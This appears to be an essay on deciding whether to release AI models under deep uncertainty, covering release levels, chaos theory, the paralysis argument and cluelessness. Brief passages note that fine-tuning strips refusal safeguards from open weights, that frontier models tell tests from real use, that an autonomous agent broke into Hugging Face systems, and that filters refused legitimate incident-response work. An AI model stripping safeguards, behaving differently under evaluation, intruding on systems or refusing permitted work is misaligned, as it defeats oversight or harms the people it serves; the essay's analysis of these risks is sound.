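# Acting responsibly when the long-run effects of releasing an AI model cannot be foreseen

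## What releasing an AI model involves and what cannot be known beforehand

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on data. Releasing the model means giving people outside the developer access to it, in any form from a restricted trial to publication of the weights. After that, the model's effects depend on other people's choices as well as the developer's. Customers build products on the model, criminals try it out, rivals study it and governments write rules with it in mind. The consequences of these later choices are the downstream effects of the release. They continue for longer than anyone can predict, so the developer has to decide whether to release the model without being able to foresee them all.

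Suppose a developer has just trained a general-purpose model that writes and checks software well. Both a hospital and an intruder could use it to find weak points in the hospital's systems. The developer has three options. It can withhold the model from everyone but its own staff. It can offer staged hosted access, where the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and a small group of outsiders uses it first. The developer then widens the group in steps, with time in between to see what happens. Or it can publish open weights, which anyone can then copy, run and modify on their own machines.

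A developer can also take these options one after another. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more broadly, and published the weights last. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI staff wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The steps can follow each other quickly. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). A developer cannot reverse the last step, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

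### What the developer can still see, change and stop

AI models can be released in ways that fall between fully "open" and fully "closed". In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the methods developers used to release generative systems from 2018 to 2022 in six levels. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale, with the image generator Midjourney v7 as an example of hosted access and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of open weights. The table below follows Solaiman's levels. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

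| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected samples | Everything, though outsiders cannot check its claims |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Watch for misuse between steps and hold back the next step |
| Hosted | An app or web page for questions and answers | Observe use, change the model, close the service |
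| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes further training | Track accounts, limit the number of requests, block users |
| Downloadable | The weights | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The same, with no selection of who gets access |

The hosted and API levels are both hosted access in the broad sense, because the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Staging means releasing a model on a timetable, and it can apply to any form of access. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A developer may not be able to keep to the timetable. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

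*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, slow it down and block an account at any time. The developer can also replace the model without notice or withdraw it. Meta took down the public demonstration of its Galactica model within three days, after users had shown what was wrong with it. But while a provider sees requests and answers, it has only a narrow view of what customers do with the answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own data, and this can override the safeguards.

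A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot monitor how people use the model, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to a user. Tse and colleagues add that a small number of harmful training examples is enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary users do not need the skill to do this themselves, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and put the altered model online for others to use.

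However, not everyone can run a published model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between what is available and what people can use. They estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000, whereas small versions of DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer. Hardware prices change, and other people produce compressed versions of large models, so when a developer publishes a model, it does not know who will be able to run it a few years later.

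### Following a release outward

Suppose the developer in the example chooses staged hosted access. The first effects are direct use and misuse, which the developer can estimate, though imperfectly. Before the release, testers can measure how well the model finds flaws in software and how often it refuses to help with an attack. Afterwards, staff can count the failures among a large number of similar requests. But frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result harder to trust. If the developer had published open weights instead, the testers would also have had to consider every version of the model that other people might make.

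Rivals then react to the release. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a capable reasoning model, along with six smaller versions. In Commey's analysis, this helped several groups more quickly obtain an adequate substitute for models that American laboratories were withholding, which shortened any head start those laboratories gained by withholding them. Whether the world was better off depends on who gained the new capability and how they used it, and Commey does not claim to know. A developer estimating the effects of its own release would have to answer the same question about rivals that have not yet decided what to do.

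Governments also respond, and they change their minds. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a rule on advanced chip exports before companies had to comply with it. In January 2026 it relaxed its rules on some chip exports to China, and in May of that year it issued guidance that kept an older licence requirement in force. These measures affect how fast a foreign rival can train a substitute for a model, although they don't regulate the model's release. A forecast of that speed made in early 2025 would have needed revision more than once within eighteen months.

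People also change how they work. Programmers stop learning a skill that the model performs for them, or a hospital reorganises its security team around it. If many products come to depend on a few base models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the products built on it at once. Nobody can say on release day whether a model will become such a base, because that depends on thousands of decisions by other firms.

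Hardly any method can predict a release's effects decades later. What users do depends partly on what rivals offer, which depends on the law, which depends on what users have done. Developers also can't estimate these effects from past frequencies, as they can a filter's failure rate, because an event such as a parliament passing a law after a scandal happens once, in circumstances that will not recur. Hindsight is of limited help because many releases affect the same society at once, and Solaiman observes that impacts may be difficult to trace to a specific system even after deployment. She also considers it infeasible to wait for long-term evidence for powerful and high-risk systems. A developer that delayed its release would learn something about other people's models and the world, but not what people would have done with its own model.

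### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

"We don't know what will happen" can describe different situations. In the first, the developer can list the possible outcomes and has good grounds for assigning them probabilities. This is risk in the narrow sense the economist Frank Knight defined in 1921. For example, to estimate the harm from failures of a hosted model's filter, testers can send it a large sample of forbidden requests, measure the share that get through, and multiply that share by the expected number of such requests and by the average damage from each one that gets through. The estimate may be off, but there is an agreed way to improve it.

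According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Whether open weights would help hospitals more than intruders is uncertain in all three ways.

Some people expect withholding a model to slow attackers down, while others expect well-funded attackers to find a substitute anyway, so that withholding mainly slows hospitals. The probabilities are also unknown. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a calculation would need, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute, how long defenders take, and how many attackers would act only because a public release made it easy. Commey then ran a calculation with illustrative values for four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed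 by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy came out best for some values, and how often it did so depended strongly on the ranges Commey allowed. Finally, people weigh the outcomes differently, and no measurement will settle that disagreement. Some fear most that a few companies will hold too much power, while others fear most that a stranger will misuse the model.

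Decision-makers usually predict the future first and then choose the best action for that prediction. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who helped develop methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that relying on predictions under such uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Unawareness goes further, because some possible outcomes have not occurred to the developer at all, or only in coarse outline. A developer might list malware, lost jobs, a copy by a rival and a dozen other effects, then find twenty years later that the largest effect of the release came through a kind of institution that nobody had imagined. The developer would have given that effect no probability, not even a small one, because it was not on the list. The example has to stay vague because any effect the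 developer could write down today would belong on the list.

A developer can know that its list is incomplete. This helps less than it seems to. An agent who knew which possibilities she was leaving out could simply assign them some probability, as *Unintended Consequences* (2026) explains. Since she does not know, she cannot predict which observation would make her give up her present view of the world. The paper describes how an agent who is conscious of this might still compare actions. In simplified notation:

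V(a) = ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · E(a)

Here V(a) is the value of an action a, and E(a) is its expected value, the average over the outcomes the developer has thought of, weighted by their probabilities. ξ(a) is her estimate of how likely the action is to produce a surprise, and v* is the value she assigns to outcomes she has not thought of. Publishing open weights plausibly has a higher ξ than withholding them, because more people do more varied things with the model. This higher ξ counts against publication if v* is lower than E(a) and in favour if v* is higher. But v* is hard to set because the developer has not considered the outcomes it covers, so a cautious developer and a hopeful one can choose different values without either making an arithmetic error.

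### What a developer could have foreseen

Responsibility for a harm usually depends on how well the person who caused it could have foreseen it. Some harms can be foreseen in detail. For example, a developer that publishes open weights can expect people to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and it knows roughly how they will do it.

Other harms are foreseeable only in kind. In February 2025 Solaiman and colleagues mentioned that content filters sometimes block legitimate requests and put users off. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Its response team first tried to analyse the evidence with frontier models behind commercial APIs, and the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. The providers had every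 reason to expect that filters would at some point obstruct honest work. That they would obstruct the investigation of a break-in by an AI agent was much harder to guess. (The case does not show that open weights are safer overall; nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.)

Some harms are impossible to conceive of beforehand. An electrical engineer in 1900, however conscientious, could not have listed computer viruses among the effects of cheap electricity, because the ideas needed to describe one did not exist yet.

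Whether a developer overlooked a harm or could not have conceived of it matters a good deal for blame. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates several meanings of "aware": a person may be attending to a possibility, may have the concepts required to think of it, or may be able to work it out with the time and computing power at hand. A developer that had the concepts but never considered the possibility has overlooked a foreseeable harm and cannot claim that it was inconceivable. The knowledge of the developer's own staff is also the wrong measure of what was foreseeable because, as Solaiman notes, a single organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to understand a system's wider impact. A criminologist or a hospital administrator might have quickly identified a harm that a team of engineers missed.

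### Judging the decision and judging the result

Two developers run the same tests, get the same results and publish the weights of equally capable models. A criminal group uses the first model to shut down a hospital, and nothing comparable happens with the second. The developers acted equally well or badly if judged by the information they had, even though one of them did something terrible if judged by the result.

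Jain (2026) argues in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* that a decision made under deep uncertainty should be judged by the information and assumptions behind it at the time, and by the standard of evidence the decision-maker applied. The results of such decisions come late, have many causes and do not reliably show whether the decision was a good one. Jain draws on 1988 work by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey on outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out even when the outcome is no evidence of the quality of the reasoning.

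If this standard judges a developer only on the information it had, the developer can improve its position by looking for less. The standard therefore has to include what the developer could have found out with reasonable effort. It also requires a record, because after a disaster people easily persuade themselves that they had seen it coming, or that nobody could have. Commey recommends a release memorandum that states how far ahead the developer looked, which groups the release affects, what evidence supports each estimate, and which events would reopen the decision. A bad result is then a reason to check the recorded reasoning, but doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

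### Two conclusions from ignorance

People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Some conclude that developers are not responsible for the harm that follows a release. They argue that nobody can answer for what nobody could foresee, and that users, rivals and governments made the choices that led to the harm. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing thought that professionals should bear responsibility for the later misuse of a system they had released. One objection to the argument is that developers can foresee some effects even if they cannot foresee others, and that foreseeing a kind of harm is already useful knowledge. A defender would reply that this knowledge gives little guidance if every option carries some foreseeable kind of harm.

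Withholding a model has long-run effects that are no easier to foresee than those of releasing it. The case for withholding is that a developer that cannot rule out grave and permanent harm has no right to impose that risk on everyone else. But if intruders find a substitute for the model sooner than hospitals do, the delay harms hospitals most. Someone who favours withholding can reply that it is still easier to reverse than release, because a developer that withholds its model this year can publish it next year.

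## Deterministic chaos and the limits of prediction

A developer can reduce some of its ignorance by running more tests, asking more people or waiting for better evidence, but in some systems this helps little. In a system with deterministic chaos, the laws are fixed, but tiny differences in the starting state grow until prediction fails. If society behaves like this, even a developer with excellent data and a correct theory could not predict the effects of its release fifty years later. Some people infer that the developer is not responsible for those effects. Others have developed an argument that it would be wrong to cause them at all.

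### How small errors grow

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a greatly simplified model of a moving fluid that used three linked equations. The equations involve no chance, so the same starting values always give the same result. But two slightly different starting states soon develop in quite different ways. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, which gave the phenomenon its popular name, the butterfly effect.

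While an error in such a system is still small, it grows on average according to this law:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

Here error(0) is the error in the measurement of the starting state, t is the time since that measurement, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The number λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth, and in a chaotic system it is greater than zero. If a is the largest error a forecaster can accept, the forecast remains useful until the time T:

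T = (1/λ) × ln(a / error(0))

The prediction horizon T depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds a fixed amount to T instead of multiplying it.

Anyone can check this on a calculator using the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x) at each step. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one thousandth.

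| Step | Starting from 0.3000 | Starting from 0.3010 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

The gap sometimes shrinks for a step, but on average it roughly doubles with each step (for this map λ is the natural logarithm of 2). An error of 10^-10 therefore reaches 0.1 after about 30 steps, because 2^30 is about a billion. If the measurement is a thousand times more precise, the error starts at 10^-13 and reaches 0.1 after about 40 steps, only ten steps later.

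Weather is the standard natural example of chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days and argues that greater intelligence would not remove limits of this kind. In pinball, for instance, neither a person nor a machine can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times first. A developer therefore could not overcome these limits by asking a more capable model to forecast the effects of a release, at least where those effects are chaotic.

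### The butterfly does not make the tornado more likely

Lorenz also remarked in his talk that if a flap can help to produce a tornado, it can equally well help to prevent one. The philosopher Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, makes this precise. Suppose that a butterfly flapped its wings in Brazil and that a tornado struck a Texas town a good while later. If the butterfly had not flapped, and everything else had been the same, the tornado very probably would not have happened. Yet the probability of the tornado is about the same with the flap as without it:

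P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado)

The two claims fit together because "the butterfly flaps" describes many slightly different movements. If the rest of the atmosphere stays exactly as it was, a few of these movements lead to a tornado in that town at that hour, and most don't. The same is true of the many ways of not flapping. In both groups, the cases that lead to a tornado are scattered finely among the others and make up about the same share. Mathematicians call this process mixing, because it resembles a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water until nobody can tell where the drop went in.

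Removing the flap is therefore like rolling the dice again. A tornado at a given place and hour is rare, so a new roll very probably gives no tornado. Sunshine over the Mojave Desert is common, so a new roll probably gives sunshine again. Park contrasts the flap with a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but the tornado would have come without it.

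Park thinks there is no correct answer to whether the flap caused the tornado. People usually say "cause" when one event predictably depends on another. In a chaotic system, one event can depend on another without being predictable from it, and ordinary usage does not settle whether to call that causation.

### Publishing on Tuesday or on Wednesday

Suppose the developer in the example publishes the model's weights openly on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday. That evening some programmers stay up late to try the model, and their partners go to bed without them. Others leave work at a different time, which slightly delays the traffic behind them.

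Changes as small as these alter who is later born. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, explain that a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. They estimate that an action that affects 700,000 days of people's lives in any way has probably altered a conception. A model with a million users would pass that figure on its first day. The resulting child goes on to affect other people's days, so the number of altered births grows with each generation.

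Forty years later, a person who exists only because the model was released on Tuesday breaks into a hospital's computers. If the developer had waited until Wednesday, this person would not have been born and this attack would almost certainly not have happened. But the developer had no reason to think that a Tuesday release would lead to more criminals being born than a Wednesday release. If society mixes as the weather does, the probability that somebody attacks the hospital that year was about the same whichever day the developer chose.

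### Two arguments from chaos

One argument ends with the developer excused:

1. Society is chaotic, so the long-run effects of a release depend on details that nobody can measure.
2. Nobody can therefore predict anything useful about those effects.
3. Nobody is responsible for effects that nobody could predict.
4. Long-run effects make up nearly everything a release does.
5. The developer is therefore not responsible for nearly everything its release does.

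The other argument starts from the same sensitivity and ends with a prohibition:

1. Over the long run a release will almost certainly lead to deaths and other serious harms that would not otherwise have happened.
2. It will also prevent such harms, and nobody has a reason to expect that it will prevent more than it causes.
3. It is harder to justify harming people than to justify failing to help them, so equal benefits to others do not make up for the harm.
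4. The developer therefore must not release the model.

These arguments cannot both be sound, since a developer that is not responsible for distant harms cannot have a duty to avoid them. They share the claim that small causes have large and unpredictable effects on society.

### Is society chaotic?

In the technical sense, chaos requires fixed laws, a defined set of possible states, and nearby states that move apart exponentially. Many authors also require mixing. Even in physics, Park notes, it is notoriously hard to prove that a system meets such conditions, and Lorenz's three equations are far simpler than the full equations for the weather. But researchers can at least use atmospheric records to estimate how fast similar weather states diverge.

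It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a society is chaotic. No two years in history are alike enough to serve as nearby starting points, and nobody has a list of all the states a society could be in. The rules also change as people learn. According to AI Impacts, markets probably involve some chaos, but when traders notice a pattern they act on it, and their trading can destroy the pattern. Road traffic can also become chaotic, though city planners try to prevent this. AI Impacts says that many such systems look unpredictable but are hard to prove chaotic.

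So the claim that society is chaotic remains unproven. This weakens the two arguments less than one might expect, because they depend only on small causes having large effects. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring for this reason, and base their argument on the biology of conception. They add that chaotic systems are often disordered in their details but orderly on a large scale, and can even be harder to disturb than simpler ones.

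### Single outcomes and averages

Even if society is chaotic, some useful predictions about it may still be possible. In the logistic map, a forecaster with a realistic measurement of the starting value cannot say whether the thousandth value will be high or low. But from almost any starting value, in the long run one third of the values fall below 0.25, one third between 0.25 and 0.75, and one third above 0.75. A forecaster can therefore know these shares without knowing the starting value. Similarly, past records show roughly how much rain falls in July, though nobody can forecast rain on a particular day next July.

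Some features of a release, like the butterfly's flap, leave the averages unchanged, while others change the rule by which the system develops. If the 4 in the logistic map becomes 3.2, nearly every starting value leads to alternation between about 0.51 and 0.80. Somebody who changed the rule this way could predict the new pattern even if they couldn't measure the starting value precisely. Climate change is a familiar example, since a lasting change in what heats or cools the air can shift the average weather even though the weather on a single day remains unpredictable.

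Releasing a model on Tuesday rather than Wednesday looks like a small disturbance, the flap of a butterfly's wings. Choosing between open weights and hosted access may change the system's rules, because it settles for a long time who can run and alter the model. Nobody has shown that such a change affects the averages of a whole society, but Park's result gives no reason to assume that it doesn't, since the result holds for one system with one set of laws after enough time has passed.

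Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, reaches a conclusion similar to Park's by another route. He assumes that many events are matters of real chance, so each action leaves open an enormous number of possible futures. He argues that the futures that could follow one routine action contain nearly the same proportions of wars, democracies and good lives as those that could follow another. He discusses a story by the philosopher James Lenman, in which a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who becomes an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Shiller thinks the bandit made Hitler's own birth possible, but probably did not make it more likely that the twentieth century would contain someone like Hitler.

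Shiller uses two coins to illustrate how an early advantage fades. One lands heads 98 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Someone starts with one coin and switches whenever the coin in use lands on its less likely side. The probability that toss number n lands on the first coin's more likely side is (1 + 0.96^n)/2, which is 98 per cent for the first toss, 83 per cent for the tenth and a little under 51 per cent for the hundredth. By then, the choice of first coin has almost no effect on the result.

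### Effects that last

Shiller limits his claim to routine actions and accepts that some special actions have lasting effects. In the coin example, the early advantage would last instead of fading if nothing could reverse it. Suppose a new rule forbids switching coins from the tenth toss onwards. Every later toss, including the thousandth, then has an 83 per cent probability of landing the way the first coin usually does.

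Social scientists speak of path dependence when early choices make some later choices easier than others, and of lock-in when a change has become very hard or impossible. Releasing a model can have such effects. If many hospitals build their software around one model, each has a reason to stay with it, and new suppliers have a reason to make their products compatible with it. Copies of published weights will also survive somewhere, whatever governments decide later, and a developer can foresee this without knowing who will hold the copies.

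The largest lock-in that writers discuss is value lock-in. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, describes the hypothesis that advanced AI could fix a civilisation's values for millions of years. He calls it speculative and doesn't try to decide whether it is true. If it were, people who shaped AI today could affect the distant future in a way that a medieval peasant could not.

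This leaves a gap in the argument that excuses the developer. A developer can describe the kinds of effects that fall between the predictable first weeks and the unpredictable births, such as the survival of copies or a growing dependence on one supplier. It may still misjudge their size or be unable to tell whether they will do good or harm. But that uncertainty is a reason to investigate them, and a developer that has not done so has a weak claim to be excused.

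The premise that nobody is responsible for unpredictable effects also depends on what counts as predictable. (Whether people deserve blame for results they did not foresee is partly a question of moral luck.) A developer can rarely be certain that a particular harm will follow, so "predictable" has to mean something like "likely enough". MacAskill and Mogensen argue that no single threshold of probability will do. A button's chance of killing one person might be just small enough to ignore, but someone who learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people ought to think again. Similarly, a developer cannot dismiss a possible disaster just because it is unlikely.

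### The duty not to harm

The argument for forbidding the release relies on a common moral conviction. Most people believe that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give the organs to five others who would otherwise die. Philosophers call such a rule a constraint on doing harm. People who accept constraints are non-consequentialists, because they deny that results alone decide whether an action is right.

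*Chaos and Constraints* (Nye 2014) argues that the butterfly effect makes it impossible to live by constraints on doing harm. Nye imagines a hermit who only tends his garden and rests. Even the hermit moves millions of times over his life, and some of these movements will cause storms that kill people. His movements will also prevent storms that would have killed about as many. If saving five people doesn't justify killing one, the lives saved don't justify the deaths. To obey the constraints, the hermit would have to stay still until he starved, or kill himself. Nye finds this absurd and concludes that there are no constraints on doing harm.

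Nye argues against limiting constraints to harm that a person intends, that closely follows the action, or that falls on known victims, as a defender of constraints might propose. He gives cases in which these limits would lead to terrible decisions. Suppose a driver can save five people from drowning by taking either of two roads. On the first, the car will press down a platform and crush one person. On the second, it will press down a platform that sets off a contraption with hundreds of parts, which will crush four. If only closely connected harm counted, the driver ought to take the second road and kill four people instead of one.

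MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gains one dollar, but a low result saves a life and a high result kills someone. A person who accepts constraints against doing harm should refuse to roll. They argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same, because the drive changes who is born and therefore who dies in later road accidents. They call this the paralysis argument because it seems to follow that people should do as little as possible.

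One objection to the paralysis argument matters especially for AI developers, who could say that the harm comes about through users' free choices, so the developers have not done it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader asked to supply a brutal dictator, who will buy the same weapons elsewhere if the trader refuses. It still seems that the trader should refuse, even though other people would do the killing.

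Another objection is that nobody can complain about an action that did not make anyone's prospects worse. Tuesday's release gives each future person the same chances as Wednesday's, so the developer could justify it to every one of them. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a town that is considering buying a self-driving ambulance. The ambulance will run over a pedestrian if this is the only way to get a larger number of patients to hospital alive. It makes everyone in the town safer on average, yet they think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

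A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, suggests instead that the duty not to harm covers only actions that make harm more likely, not every action without which the harm would not have occurred. On this view, a person's parents caused her birth by marrying, but her mother's schoolteacher did not, even if she would never have been born without him.

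This reply fits well with Park's result and explains most of the examples. The surgeon makes the patient's death nearly certain. Whoever rolls the dice creates a new risk of killing, and so does the town that buys the ambulance. The driver who takes the second road knows that four people will die. But the developer that publishes on Tuesday rather than Wednesday makes no kind of harm more likely. The arms trader is harder to explain, because his sale seems wrong even though it doesn't make the murders more likely. A defender of the reply could say that the trader knowingly supplies a particular crime, while the developer knows nothing about the burglar forty years later. That answer is plausible, but it adds a second condition to a simple rule.

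The paralysis argument would be a poor reason to withhold the model. A developer that withholds it still has to guard the weights, pay its staff and tell its customers something, and all of this changes people's days too. If distant and unpredictable harms make the release wrong, they also make running the company wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen treat paralysis as an absurd conclusion. They think the best way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future, because an action with that aim has a long-term benefit to set against its long-term harms.

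### Which distant effects a developer should consider

Friederich approaches the problem by distinguishing sensitive from insensitive causation, a difference of degree. A causal connection is sensitive if a small change in the circumstances would have broken it. The burglar's birth depended on the Tuesday release, but also on a late bus and many other details. Insensitive connections hold in many different circumstances. Pressing a switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather, and smoking causes cancer in people with very different lives.

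Friederich argues that people may set sensitively caused effects aside. To single out the release as the cause of the burglar's birth would be arbitrary, when so many other events were just as necessary. And if everyone were responsible for effects like this, everyone would be responsible for nearly everything. This is a reply to both arguments from chaos. It frees the developer from answering for the burglar, and at the same time it removes the burglar from the harms that were supposed to forbid the release. (Whether unknown effects may also be ignored when calculating expected value is a separate question.)

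People cannot dismiss insensitively caused effects in the same way, but they can study them. Friederich's example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets against malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether the nets might make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, lead to unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent tasks. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the nets' benefits. A developer could list possible harms from its model, such as attackers finding flaws faster than hospitals can repair them, or programmers losing the ability to check code themselves. Such effects would occur in many hospitals and firms, so evidence from a few of them would give some indication of what to expect in the rest.

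Insensitive effects can work against each other. Research on cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight might reduce warming directly, but it might also make governments less willing to cut emissions. Friederich sees the same problem in attempts to make advanced AI safer by developing it ahead of less careful competitors, because this could bring dangerous systems into existence before anyone knows how to control them. He thinks such conflicts are typical of efforts to shape the far future. This weakens the solution that MacAskill and Mogensen propose. When a developer releases a model to benefit future generations, that long-term aim is little evidence that the release will benefit them.

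### Measuring once and measuring often

Because the prediction horizon grows so slowly with precision, a developer who wants to predict chaotic effects gains little from making one very thorough forecast before release. Measuring more often helps much more. In the logistic map, someone who measures the value once, with an error of 10^-13, loses track of it after about 40 steps. Someone whose measurements are a thousand times less precise, but who repeats them every 20 steps, rarely has an error above 0.001. Similarly, AI Impacts points out that people can influence the weather a little, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainty builds up.

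With staged hosted access, a developer can make a new short forecast before each step. With open weights, it can still revise its forecasts, but it can no longer change copies that people have already downloaded. In either case, it cannot learn who will be born because of the release date it chose. It can find out how often people try to use the model against hospitals in the first month and how often they succeed, and it is still responsible for checking even though the long-run effects are chaotic.

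## Whether unknown long-run effects cancel out

The date a model is released can affect who is later born, including, for example, a future burglar. Even if nobody blames the developer for the burglaries, such effects complicate the choice between publishing the weights and withholding them. To compare these options by their consequences, the developer seems to need to know every consequence, but it can foresee very few. People often reply that the unforeseen effects cancel out, since a release date is as likely to lead to the birth of a future surgeon as a future burglar. How good this reply is depends on what "cancel out" means and which effects the developer has in mind.

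### Lenman's objection

In 2000 James Lenman, who told the story of the bandit, published an attack on consequentialism, the view that results alone decide whether an action is right. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarizes his argument. Many of the most important things people do, and many trivial ones like the choice of Tuesday, affect who is born and so have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that consequentialism cannot guide choices. On this view, a developer that carefully estimates how many hospital break-ins its model would prevent still learns almost nothing about whether publishing it would make the world better.

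Giving up consequentialism does not remove the difficulty because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. A developer that also believes in duties of honesty still wants to know whether publishing does more good than harm. Lenman's argument also does not show that distant consequences are unimportant. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can reliably track it.

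### Why the effects do not cancel in fact

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that effects on births do not, since they multiply with each generation. This is compatible with Shiller's coin example, where the action's influence on probabilities fades but the events themselves still turn out differently.

Others accept that the effects stay large but expect the good and bad ones to balance. Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. Suppose each unseen effect is independent of the others and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The total of n such effects is zero on average, but its typical size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 × √n, which grows with n. The table compares this total with a foreseeable benefit of 5.

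| Number of unseen effects | Average total | Typical size of the total | Chance that the total outweighs a benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 80 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 800 | just under 50% |

The total of the unknown effects keeps growing compared with the fixed benefit. Cancellation sounds plausible because the total shrinks as a percentage of the number of effects, from 8 per cent in the first row to less than a tenth of one per cent in the last. Greaves therefore accepts part of Lenman's objection, agreeing that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will actually turn out better than another.

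### Why they can cancel in expectation

A developer doesn't have to know which action will turn out better. It can compare expected values, and here Greaves thinks that effects like the burglar do cancel. There is a story in which a Tuesday release leads to his birth and a Wednesday release does not. There is also a mirror story with the days swapped, which is exactly as plausible. (Chaos is one source of such pairs.) If each story has probability q and the burglar does harm h, their contribution to the difference in expected value between Tuesday and Wednesday is:

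q × (−h) + q × (+h) = 0

The average is zero however large h is, just as a fair million-dollar bet on a coin toss has an expected value of zero even though everyone who takes it wins or loses a million.

Lenman had already objected to this step, which relies on the principle of indifference. Under this principle, people should give two possibilities equal probabilities if they have no more evidence for one than for the other. Applying it everywhere leads to contradictions. In Greaves's example, somebody is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability that the book is red is one half. If they are red, blue, green and seven other colours, it is one tenth. The evidence doesn't favour either way of dividing the possibilities.

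Greaves thinks this shows only that the principle needs limits, though she admits that nobody has yet stated the right ones. People rely on some version of it when they expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, and doctors do too when they interpret medical trials. She finds it obvious that the principle works for exact mirror stories. Lok Lam Yim (2019), however, argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between these simple cases and harder ones fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. But anyone who rejects indifference even for mirror stories needs another reason not to worry about whether to publish on a Tuesday.

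### Real reasons on both sides

In Greaves's harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, a story in which one action turns out better has no equally plausible counterpart favoring the other. She describes these as cases where there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be much better than those of the other, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

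The choice between publishing weights and withholding them meets all three conditions. A small hospital can use published weights to check its own software without sending confidential code to another company. An attacker can use the same weights to search thousands of hospitals for one flaw, and needs only one hospital that has not repaired it.

Publication may also speed up rivals, who can build on the model and may feel pressed to release their next one with less testing. Or it may alarm a parliament into passing a law, well or badly designed, that slows all developers down. Open weights can spread power by giving universities and small firms a model they would otherwise have to rent from a few large companies. But whoever owns the most computers can run the most copies, and a government could use those copies to watch its citizens.

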